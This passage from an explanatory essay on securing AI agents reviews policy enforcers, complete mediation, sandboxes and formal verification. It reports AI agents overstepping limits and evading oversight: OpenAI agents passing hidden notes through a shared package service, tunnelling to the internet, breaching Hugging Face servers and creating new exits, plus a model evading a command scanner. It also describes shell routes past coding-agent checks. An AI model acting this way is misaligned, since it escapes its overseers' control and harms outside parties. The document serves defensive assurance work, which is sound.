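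The simulated compromised model succeeded in 23.1% of episodes against the strictest enforcer, corresponding to 3 of the 13 tasks, using only permitted actions such as writing a false report. None of these successes counted as severe, and the average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10. But Aljumaily and colleagues assigned severity by tool, so writing a file always scores 3, even if the file is a false pressure report that might lead an engineer to make a dangerous decision. The result is good evidence that the enforcer kept the model away from the most powerful tools, but it does little to show that the remaining harm would be small.

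The strictest enforcer also started with a complete policy. A company would lack that advantage, and writing a complete policy for a real workplace may be harder than enforcing one. The enforcer's permissions were identical to the list that the judging program used to decide which actions were authorised, so Aljumaily and colleagues say its near-perfect record on the attacks it covers is partly a result of this setup. When they included each of its rules with a probability of only 80%, the average harm from the compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62. At 60% it was 3.21.

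They also tested defences that act on the model. A warning in the prompt barely affected the smaller model but reduced the larger one's compliance from 86% to 55%. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector, which was the same model acting as a classifier, reduced compliance to 12% and 0%. This contradicts their simulation's assumption that such defences weaken with repeated attempts until every attack succeeds. In a separate test with the smaller model, they rejected their assumption that attacks can be ranked on a single scale of strength. However, the real models faced only fixed attacks, so these runs do not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The runs also provide no evidence about frontier models.

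### Asking a person to decide

When no rule can distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one, the company could ask a person to judge the action. Aljumaily and colleagues studied this only in simulation, assuming a reviewer who catches 90% of forbidden requests at first and fewer as the requests accumulate.

The strictest enforcer already blocked all severe actions, so asking the reviewer to approve them added nothing. Also asking about less severe actions whenever the agent had read untrusted material reduced the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. The reviewer had to consider about 0.57 requests per ordinary task.

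A reviewer with no enforcer gave almost no protection. The compromised model kept submitting requests and obtained approval for a severe action in every episode. Even with a reviewer who never tired, the model succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, because a person who catches each forbidden request with 90% probability has only about a 7% chance of catching 25 in a row. Most of the protection came from an enforced invariant that automatically refused all requests after the first in an episode, which cut the rate of severe actions to 17.3%.

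No human reviewer took part, so these figures follow from the assumed abilities. The assumption that a reviewer recognises 90% of false reports is especially doubtful. If the finance director has only the agent's report, she, like an enforcer, can't tell a true report from a convincing false one, so human approval adds information only when the person has another source.

### How a company could settle the question

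The most useful test for a harm is to look for two situations where the enforcer receives the same information but should make opposite decisions. If such a pair exists, no rule based on that information can prevent the harm without also refusing some legitimate actions. The company must then accept the refusals, accept the risk or give the enforcer more information.

A computer can do this search on a finite list of situations by comparing every acceptable case with every unacceptable one. A company with 3,000 genuine invoices and descriptions of 40 possible frauds would need 120,000 comparisons, which take very little time. Alglave and Cousot prove that choosing the smallest sufficient set of information sources is NP-complete, but a company with ten candidate sources has only 1,024 combinations to try.

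This test covers only the frauds somebody thought of, so the company should also ask people who know the policy in detail to act as the compromised model and find the most damaging sequence of actions the enforcer would allow. For the simple payment policy, they would find the €250,000 loss, and they might find the hidden messages in the amounts. If the company can bear the worst result, it can make its argument about payments without evidence about the model. Otherwise, it can tighten the policy and repeat the exercise.

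A rule about observable actions can't separate a false weekly report from a true one, because both can have the same recipient, length and date. The company could have the enforcer fill in the delivery figures directly from the warehouse records. A rule would then cover that part of the report, and the agent would write only the commentary.

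## Does every effect pass through the enforcer?

A proof about an enforcer covers only the requests that reach it. If the invoice agent can also log in to the bank's website, the enforcer may keep its own total below €50,000 every day while the agent empties the account. Moon and Varshney assume complete mediation instead of proving it, as do David and colleagues. To check that assumption, an assessor has to look beyond the enforcer's code and examine the network, the other programs on the machine, the places where staff keep passwords, and the staff themselves.

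How much the company must examine depends on the invariant. For a limit on payments, it must account for every way money can leave its bank account. A rule that supplier data must stay inside the company requires the same for information, which can leave in many more ways.

### The invoice agent's ways out

The agent's direct route to the bank is the obvious one to guard, but an agent on an ordinary company server has several others:

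| Channel | What could leave through it | How the company could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank interface | Payments | Only the enforcer holds the bank credentials |
| Email | Invoice data, or a request that a colleague make a payment | The enforcer checks recipients, and staff never change payees because of an email |
| Logs | Data that a logging service copies to an outside supplier | Store the logs on a machine that sends nothing out |
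| Name lookup, which turns web addresses into numerical ones | Queries that the lookup service forwards to outside servers | Answer only for a fixed list of names |
| Software mirror, an internal copy of public software packages | Requests that the mirror sends to the internet | Install the packages in advance and remove the mirror |
| Memory shared with other agents | Requests that an agent with wider access then carries out | Give each agent separate storage, or analyse the group as one agent |
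| Connection to the model's provider | Everything the agent reads | Run the model in-house, or add the provider to the trusted base |
| People who read the agent's output | Decisions based on what it writes | Give them a second source of information |

A list written from memory will probably omit something, so the company needs a reason to believe that its list is complete. For payments, the bank acts only on instructions from holders of valid credentials, so the company can ask it for a list of every person and program that can authorise a payment. If the enforcer is the only program on the bank's list, and the people on it never authorise a payment on the agent's word alone, the agent's other channels cannot move money. This argument fails if the agent can read an old email that contains a copy of the credentials.

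Information has no equivalent of the bank, so the company has to work forwards from the agent. It can start with a machine that has no connections, then add channels one at a time and follow each to its far end. One way to do this is to draw a diagram with a point for every program, machine and person, and an arrow wherever one can send something to another. Complete mediation holds in the diagram if deleting the enforcer leaves no path from the agent to the outside world.

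A computer can check almost instantly whether every effect passes through the enforcer. A diagram passes if its only arrows are agent → enforcer → bank. If the company adds agent → mirror → internet, the diagram fails, and the company must remove one of the new arrows or put another enforcer on that path.

The hard part is drawing every arrow. One may be missing because nobody remembered a service, because a colleague recently changed a setting, or because a flaw in a program lets it do something its designers never intended. An agent that gains enough access can also create new arrows.

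### Checks on individual tools

The enforcer's location determines which of the agent's effects it can cover. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for such systems, describes four possible locations: a gateway that handles the agent's tool calls, the software development kit used to build the agent, the operating system's kernel, and the agent vendor's own product. An enforcer that handles tool calls can apply a precise policy to typed actions, but it covers only the tools that developers connected to it. If the agent also has a general shell, it can often use the shell to do the same job without going through the enforcer.

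In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor, and they argue that these agents now do the work of an operating system without its protections. They compared the agents with a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found no counterpart for 65. They based most of the comparison on documents and source code, but also ran 13 experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms.

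Each run took place in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model to test whether the surrounding software would block a compromised model. In other runs, a real model chose its own actions, and the team repeated each of these tests five times. They inspected the container after each run instead of relying on what the tools reported, and they counted an action as blocked only if they had confirmed that the agent attempted it.

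Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command in that mode wrote to the same place. Shell commands in Codex CLI and Claude Code also did so in their most permissive modes. When a real model controlled Gemini CLI, it wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. In stricter modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox in the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code relies on an approval prompt.

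Network access had the same weakness. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI reached the server in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one. In Claude Code the model never attempted the connection, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's choice rather than a barrier. A company that observed only Claude Code's five runs might have concluded that it blocks such connections.

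Under all three agents, a process could also read secrets such as access keys from another process belonging to the same user. If the invoice agent's enforcer ran under the agent's user account and held its bank credentials in its process, the agent could read them and contact the bank directly. When Claude Code stopped a background task, it reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. If a company ended the invoice agent's work this way, a program could keep acting on the company's behalf. Codex CLI stopped its tasks properly, while Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping them.

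The study used a single model and particular versions of the three products, without their interactive interfaces, so some results will change with the next update. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, by the study's calculation. The scripted results are more certain, since one successful write is enough to show that a route exists.

### Confining the whole agent

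The alternative is to put the agent, its shell and every script it writes inside one boundary, and to check what crosses it. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built such an enforcer for coding agents. Kairos runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine with three channels to the outside: the project's files, the network, and the terminal through which the user sets a task and receives the answer. A write to the project reaches Kairos in the same form whether it comes from a file tool, a shell command or a script.

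For each effect that the agent proposes, Kairos can release it, refuse it or hold it for a later decision. It offers three guarantees:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through Kairos.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before Kairos releases it.
3. An effect that Kairos refuses never becomes observable from outside.

Hempel and colleagues claim these guarantees even for an agent that is fully hostile, on three assumptions:

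- The channels that Kairos checks are the only ones to the outside.
- The company that provides the model does not collude with the attacker. Kairos logs the agent's traffic with the provider but always lets it through.
- The host machine and Kairos itself are trustworthy and work correctly.

The guarantees follow almost immediately from these assumptions, so an assessor should spend most of the effort on the assumptions. The analysis excludes escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels and harm done by the agent's written answer alone. The assumption about the provider also needs scrutiny, because if the provider's service can fetch web pages for the model, a channel that Kairos treats as internal leads to the internet. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove this problem, but companies can rarely do that with the most capable models.

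Holding an effect is useful when its purpose is not yet clear. In one example, an online guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects have such scripts. Kairos applies the change to a copy of the files that only the agent uses, and the agent keeps working. When the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, the policy blocks the request. A reviewer, either a person or a second language model, can then discard the script before it reaches the real project.

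Kairos treats outgoing requests differently. If the agent does not need the reply, Kairos holds the request and returns a stand-in answer. If the agent needs the reply, for example to read a web page, Kairos must decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

These guarantees ensure that effects wait for a decision, but the decision can still be wrong. Kairos releases an effect without review if the values that steer it, such as a recipient's address, come from sources the operator trusts and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It traces these values by comparing text that entered the virtual machine with text that is leaving. An agent could defeat this by encoding a secret before sending it, so the analysis of these decisions assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise values. If the model is compromised, only the three guarantees about confinement still hold.

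On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 cases of injected instructions, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos, compared with 82.7% without protection. However, the benchmark simulates its tools inside a single program, with no virtual machine to escape from, and an adapter turned each tool call into an event for Kairos. The results are therefore evidence about the policy and the reviewing model, but not about whether an agent can get round the boundary.

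Confinement makes an agent's actions harder to interpret, because an enforcer at the boundary receives file operations and web requests and has to work out that one of them is a payment. Hempel and colleagues consider checks on tools and checks at the boundary complementary. The company could confine the whole invoice agent in a virtual machine whose only outward channel leads to the payment enforcer. The agent could still write and run any program, but the program could affect things outside only by submitting a typed payment request.

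### Differences between the check and the action

An effect may pass through the enforcer and still differ from the one the enforcer approved. This can happen when two programs interpret the same request differently. Suppose the agent asks to pay "9.500" euros. The enforcer treats the full stop as a decimal point and adds €9.50 to the day's total. The bank's software follows the German convention, in which a full stop separates thousands, and pays €9,500. By repeating the request, the agent could spend about €50 million before the enforcer's total reached €50,000, if the account held that much.

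The company can prevent this by having the enforcer write the message to the bank and never forward the agent's text. The enforcer converts the agent's request into a payee number and a whole number of cents, checks both, and then writes them into the message. The bank's interface must also give those fields the same meaning as the enforcer does, which the company can confirm with the bank and test with small payments.

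Free text is harder to protect. Kairos ignores capitalisation and spaces when it compares values, so it would accept "Report" as a match for a trusted file called "report", although Linux treats them as two files. A scanner that judges commands by their wording has a similar problem, because the same task can be worded in many ways. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the OpenAI model built for long tasks, whose internal deployment the company paused, took steps to get past a scanner and openly stated that purpose. OpenAI responded with a monitor that tracks where a whole session is heading and can pause it. The monitor may catch more attempts, but it relies on a judgement about behaviour and does not enforce an invariant.

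Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts, so that users agreed to one action while the system performed another. The enforcer should therefore generate any approval prompt from the exact values it will send.

The request can also change after the check. If the agent puts a payment request in a shared file, it could change the payee after the enforcer approves the request but before the payment program reads the file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. The enforcer can prevent it by making a private copy of the request, then checking and sending that copy. It must also do this for anything else that determines the payment, including the account number linked to the supplier's name.

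Li and colleagues looked for a related fault in coding agents, in which an agent reads a file, someone else edits it, and the agent then overwrites the edit. Only Claude Code's own writing tool checked whether the file had changed. With a real model in control, the other person's edit still survived in all 99 valid runs, usually because the model reread the file before writing. This is reassuring about ordinary accidents, but the protection depended on the model's behavior, and a compromised model might not behave the same way.

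Holding an effect for later review lengthens the time between the enforcer's check and the effect itself. A payment that fitted the budget at ten o'clock may not fit it at noon. Just before releasing the effect, the enforcer should repeat any check that depends on current facts.

### Tools and services with authority of their own

Even an unaltered request can do harm if the program that receives it has permissions the agent lacks. Suppose the invoice agent may look up suppliers, and the lookup tool connects to the supplier database with an administrator's account. If the agent can word its query so that the tool also changes a supplier's bank details, the enforcer records a permitted lookup. The next payment names a listed supplier and a permitted amount, but the money goes to the attacker.

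Security researchers call the tool in this example a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The agent can be one too, such as when a fraudster uses a fake invoice to trick an honest agent into requesting a payment. The fraudster is then using the agent's access to the company's money.

Errico observes that companies often give agents far more authority than the agents need, such as a calendar tool with administrative control of a whole workspace or a tool for reading a database that can also write to it. In the company's case, a lookup tool with a read-only account could not change bank details, however the agent worded its query. A more general remedy is a capability, a token that identifies one resource and grants a specific right to it. A tool that can act only with the capabilities attached to a request has no extra authority to misuse.

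Helper agents raise the same problem. In all 45 runs of Li and colleagues' experiments, a helper could write outside the project folder whenever its parent agent could. If the invoice agent starts a helper to read one PDF, the helper may receive all of the invoice agent's access, although the task needs almost none.

An enforcer does not control what a permitted service does after the agent contacts it. If the policy lets the agent send requests to a software mirror that can reach the internet, then "the agent cannot reach the internet" is true only while nobody can make the mirror send anything except legitimate package requests. The mirror is therefore part of the trusted base. It may be a large commercial product designed for cooperative users, yet the company would have to rely on it to withstand the most capable attacker that the assurance argument considers.

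### Containment failures in 2026

OpenAI's sandboxes had this weakness in the months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages.

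The arrangement depended on several assumptions, which failed at different times. One was that agents on separate tasks could not communicate. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the breach that it had given agents shared Artifactory credentials so that they could install packages. In May, agents began using them to leave notes for one another. The permissions already allowed this, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw.

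OpenAI had also assumed that Artifactory would contact the internet only to fetch packages. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send other requests through Artifactory. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not know the activity's significance. In late June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

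After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had identified. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new way to exchange notes and a new route to the internet. The repairs had closed the known routes, but OpenAI treated them as if they had restored isolation.

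On 9 July, outbound traffic controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through Artifactory. The failure was in the Artifactory path, since the controls had worked on the direct one.

Once outside, the agents found working credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, including 14 for Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI controlled the credentials it gave its agents, but not those they could find. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and used it to create new connection points to the internet, adding paths that were not in the company's diagram. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, 55 days after they first reached the internet.

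Most of this comes from OpenAI's own investigation, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days (METR, 2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so there is less independent evidence about the earlier failures in training. OpenAI was also running the evaluations without many of the safeguards it applies to customers' use of its models.

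OpenAI afterwards tightened its sandboxes and network controls and barred high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some tasks need. Another agent nevertheless escaped on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. It sent queries to a public chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses, which broke the assumption that address lookup could not carry its messages to an outside service. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and paused training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed the repair and carried out further adversarial tests.

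In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents had open internet access while they tried to break into a simulated network, but the institute did not explicitly tell them how they could use that access. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulation, and the institute named the missing instructions as a possible contributing cause. The test relied on the agents choosing to stay inside the simulation. Clearer instructions might have helped, but there would still have been no enforcer between the agents and the internet.

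Other developers have had similar failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's cases to misconfigured evaluations. Those evaluations relied on the false assumption that the test environment matched its design. Meta's tests must also have had some route to real systems, intended or not.

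These incidents all concern the claim that an agent cannot reach anything outside a boundary, which is harder to establish than a limit on payments. They are less relevant to a payment limit because the company can defend it from the bank's side. But the agents did find other people's credentials, and an agent with someone else's credentials might be able to make payments that the limit doesn't cover.

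### Evidence for a claim of complete mediation

An assessor should first ask for the list of channels and the reason for believing it complete. The best reason is that the isolated machine starts with no connections and a program builds the diagram from the settings actually in force. Product documentation is a weaker basis. When Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms they had already analysed on paper, the experiments changed two of their conclusions and refined seven more.

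The assessor can then replace the model with a script that attempts every forbidden effect through every channel. For the invoice agent, the script would try to contact the bank from the shell, a newly written program, a helper agent and a process that keeps running after its task ends. The assessor should check for results at the bank or at the outer edge of the network, because a tool's own report may be wrong. One successful attempt disproves the claim that every effect passes through the enforcer, but, as with Anderson's tiger teams, repeated failures provide no evidence about routes that nobody tried.

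To find further routes, the company needs capable attackers with a reason to keep looking. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also became more likely to join in as they spent more effort on a task. An adversarial test made up of short, solvable tasks might therefore miss the behaviour. Testers should include impossible tasks, allow long runs and let several agents work at once, using a copy of the system that is not connected to real accounts.

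Records that the agent cannot edit provide another check. Each evening, the company can compare the bank's statement with the enforcer's log. Any payment that appears only on the statement bypassed the enforcer. If the records match, no payment bypassed it that day, though a way to do so may still exist. The company can make the same comparison for network traffic if a separate device at the edge of the network counts every connection, including name lookups.

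This evidence describes the system on the day of the test. OpenAI recommends repeating adversarial tests continually, because an unrelated change can open a gap. The company should repeat its checks whenever it adds a tool, changes a network setting or updates a service that the agent can contact. After a failure, it should rerun every test before the agent returns to work, because testing only the repaired flaw would not have revealed the second route through Artifactory.

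## Is the enforcer correct, and does its proof describe what runs?

Once every payment has to pass through the invoice agent's enforcer, the daily limit depends on whether the enforcer decides correctly. A proof can be strong evidence that it does. But a proof relates one formal description to another, while the company relies on a machine that runs compiled code. Four gaps lie between what the company wants and what that machine does:

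1. From intention to specification. The company wants to pay each invoice only once, but its formal rules limit only the amounts.
2. From specification to source code. The rules count every payment towards the daily total, but the programmer forgot to count payments that the bank had delayed.
3. From source code to compiled program. The source code compares each amount with the limit correctly, but a fault in the compiler reverses the comparison.
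4. From program to hardware. The compiled program is correct, but a faulty memory chip changes the stored total.

Software verification mainly checks that source code meets its specification, and some projects extend their proofs to the compiled program. Other evidence is needed to show that the specification matches what people intended and that the hardware behaves as expected.

### What the seL4 proof covers and assumes

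seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. A company could run an AI agent and its enforcer as separate programs on one machine and rely on seL4 to keep the agent out of the enforcer's memory.

According to seL4's overview of its proofs, the C code of every verified configuration behaves exactly as the specification requires. Further proofs show that the specification enforces security properties, such as preventing a program from changing data without permission. For some configurations, an automatic tool also checks the compiled program against the C code, so the compiler and linker need not be trusted.

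seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers still take for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code are correct on ARM processors, with a similar amount on others.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly.
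- The developers identified every condition that the kernel must meet for its own use of memory to be predictable. The proof checks the conditions on their list but cannot show that the list is complete.
- Other devices either cannot write directly to memory or do not misuse that ability.

The assumption about devices could easily fail in practice. Many network cards copy incoming data straight into memory, and such a card could overwrite the kernel or the enforcer. If the agent controls the card's driver, the proof of isolation no longer applies unless someone has verified the driver. The company should therefore prevent the agent from controlling such drivers.

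The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing channels, such as signals sent through the speed of a shared processor. These matter for a rule that supplier data must stay inside the company, though they don't threaten a limit on payments. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes efforts to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks through the processor's internal state. Those efforts rely entirely on a new "hardware–software contract", so the company would still need evidence that its processor satisfies the contract.

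Sison also describes a "long-unbridged" gap between the kernel's formal specifications and the description of its behaviour that a verified program would need to build on. A company that proved its enforcer correct and ran it on seL4 would have two proofs, but not automatically one that covers both. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not include.

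A proof with a list of assumptions is still much better than no proof. An assessor can concentrate on a few small pieces, which the developers say they have thoroughly reviewed by hand, instead of many thousands of lines of code.

### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol to keep the copies consistent. The team found the bugs over more than eight months by reading the code and testing the servers with duplicated and reordered messages and simulated disk errors.

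| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols that the developers had proved correct | 0 | None |
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied a duplicated message twice |
| Specifications | 2 | A check could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool treated a crash of the prover as success |

The shim layers had bugs because their developers wrongly assumed that the network delivers each message exactly once, that a server receives a whole request in one read, and that a write to disk finishes even if the server crashes. Another bug was in code generated from a proved function. The code ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, which the proof did not rule out because it did not cover memory use.

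A bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command in the text of the first, because Verdi separated commands with line breaks but did not check for line breaks inside the data. If the invoice enforcer sent payments to the bank in the same way, the agent could hide a second payment in the reference text of a permitted one.

The other bug affected restarting servers. If a server could not open the saved records of its earlier operations, perhaps because too many files were open, it carried on as if there were none. An enforcer with this fault could restart in the afternoon with a total of zero and allow another €50,000.

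Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang. That is bad for a system meant to stay available, but a crashed enforcer usually makes no payments, so many such bugs would leave the daily limit intact.

An IronFleet server carried out a repeated request only once, but IronFleet's specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove. A customer who assumed the proof covered repeated requests would still have been wrong.

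IronFleet also had a bug in its build tool, which stopped reading Dafny's output after the success message and missed the next message, a report that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed this way, the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". The developers have since fixed the bug. Moon and Varshney's own proof, written in IronFleet's style, also depends on Dafny.

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because such protocols are known to be hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since those systems are larger and have far more users. They also looked mainly at source code and specifications and did not search the operating system or the core of the verifier, so the clustering of bugs around the proved code may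 partly reflect where they looked.

They attribute the result to the redundancy that a proof adds. Proved code can violate a proved property only if someone makes a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. In the shim layer, which has no proof, a single mistake is enough. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components of the three systems, and the team found no shim bugs in it.

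### Faults between source code and compiled program

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers by compiling each randomly generated program with several of them and comparing the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

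One compiler mistranslated a correct comparison of 1 with 255, so the compiled program reported 1 as the larger number. A similar compiler bug could make an enforcer accept amounts above the limit. Yang and colleagues also describe how programmers reorganising code in a Google sandbox accidentally introduced an operation that C leaves undefined. Compilers may do anything with such an operation, and in this case the compiler removed a safety check. The mistake was in the source code, but someone reading that code would still have seen the check.

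CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved most of its translation steps correct. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its unproved front end that made it produce wrong code. Two more came from an incomplete formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the maximum size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the oversized numbers, so neither of these two bugs produced a faulty program.

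Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, where a program is rearranged to make it run faster. CompCert had proofs for these stages, and about six years of processor time turned up no such bugs in them. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bugs Yang and colleagues had reported. By early 2011, they could no longer find cases where the version under development produced wrong code.

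Some projects avoid the ordinary compiler. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes SampCert, a proved program that Amazon has deployed to protect people's privacy by adding random noise to statistics. Its developers translate the proved code with their own tool, so the trusted base includes that tool instead of the Lean compiler. This helps if the tool is simpler or better tested than the compiler.

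### The Wi-Fi handshake that had a proof

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure, and it had been in use for 14 years when *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to attack it. An attacker who causes the device to receive the third message again can make it reinstall a key it is already using. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, so the encryption no longer protects the data properly.

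The handshake's proof was still correct. It established that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity, and both remained true during the attack. According to a summary for the Black Hat security conference, also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. The encryption method had its own proof, and the flaw was in how the handshake and the encryption worked together.

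Vanhoef and Piessens proposed informal countermeasures, but in 2018 they found new versions of the attack that got around them. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) presented the first formal model of the protocol detailed enough to reveal the original attacks. The model covered the handshake, the encryption and several other mechanisms together, and the paper's proof supported some of the improved countermeasures.

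An enforcer and a bank could both have correct proofs and still let one approved payment be made twice. Suppose the enforcer digitally signs each approved payment, and the bank pays whenever the signature is valid. If the bank does not record which messages it has already processed, anyone who resends a signed message can trigger a second payment, while the enforcer's total includes only the first. The specification therefore has to cover the enforcer and the bank together.

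In all these cases, the proved parts worked well, and the failures occurred where those parts met something the proof had left out or described wrongly. A company therefore has good reason to prove its enforcer correct, and should then spend most of its testing effort on the code and assumptions around the proof.

### An adversary that searches for rare flaws

Many of these bugs appear only in unusual conditions, such as a line break in a payment reference, but a compromised model can search for those conditions and create them.

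kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search of this kind in 2026. AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, and proved its core correct in Lean. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation, so that another AI agent would not learn that the code was verified, and asked that agent to find flaws. Over about 19 hours, it ran the program almost 106 million times on inputs designed to break it.

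The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. It also found a flaw in lean-zip's archive reader, which had not been proved correct. A 156-byte file could trigger either flaw. The runtime flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

The speed of this search shows why average reliability is the wrong measure. Suppose one request in 10 million triggers a flaw in the invoice enforcer. A company that processes 100 ordinary invoices a day would wait about 274 years, on average, for the first failure. A purely random search at the lean-zip experiment's rate of about 1,500 attempts a second would trigger the flaw in less than two hours on average, and a model that can read the source code might need only one attempt.

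The company should instead estimate the probability that the enforcer has any flaw the model can reach, the quantity used in the two-channel bound. It can also slow the model's search for flaws by not giving it a copy of the enforcer. With a copy, the model can make millions of attempts that nobody sees, but attempts against the live enforcer leave a record.

By 2026, models had become useful for finding flaws even in heavily examined software. For example, OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory. The kirancodes.me article also says that Anthropic apparently held back its Mythos model because it was skilled at finding vulnerabilities. In July, an engineer used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a flaw in the core of Lean, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July.

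Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws before deployment. The company could have a capable model attack a copy of the enforcer for several weeks, and then fix any flaws the model finds. If the attacks fail, that is better evidence that the enforcer is correct than the same number of ordinary invoices handled without error, but it may count for little once a more capable model becomes available. The company should repeat the search whenever it upgrades the agent.

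### Proofs written by machines

Machine-written proofs have become much more common. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a general-purpose AI translated an existing compression library into Lean and proved the result correct, which "was not expected to be possible yet." *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote specifications and proofs for three existing programs with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

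Proved enforcers are also in commercial use. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud services use Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what, and Cedar's developers verify it with Lean. A company that wants a proved enforcer may therefore be able to use existing components and have an AI write much of the remaining proof.

Machine-written proofs are only as reliable as their checker. Lean's checker is a small kernel that accepts a theorem only if it follows from stated axioms by permitted rules, so an invalid proof can pass only if the kernel has a bug.

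In July 2026, people found several such bugs. Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof was false, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because it exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda.

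According to Lean's release notes of 28 July, the kernel bug allowed any statement to be proved, even under the procedure recommended for proofs from dishonest authors. The developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report. De Moura says this will keep happening because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

Another problem appeared in Lean in September. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function that should return part of a piece of text. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used the two results to derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The kernel was sound, but the false proof relied on an option that lets compiled code settle a step.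 This option adds the compiler to the trusted base, and a list of the proof's axioms revealed its use.

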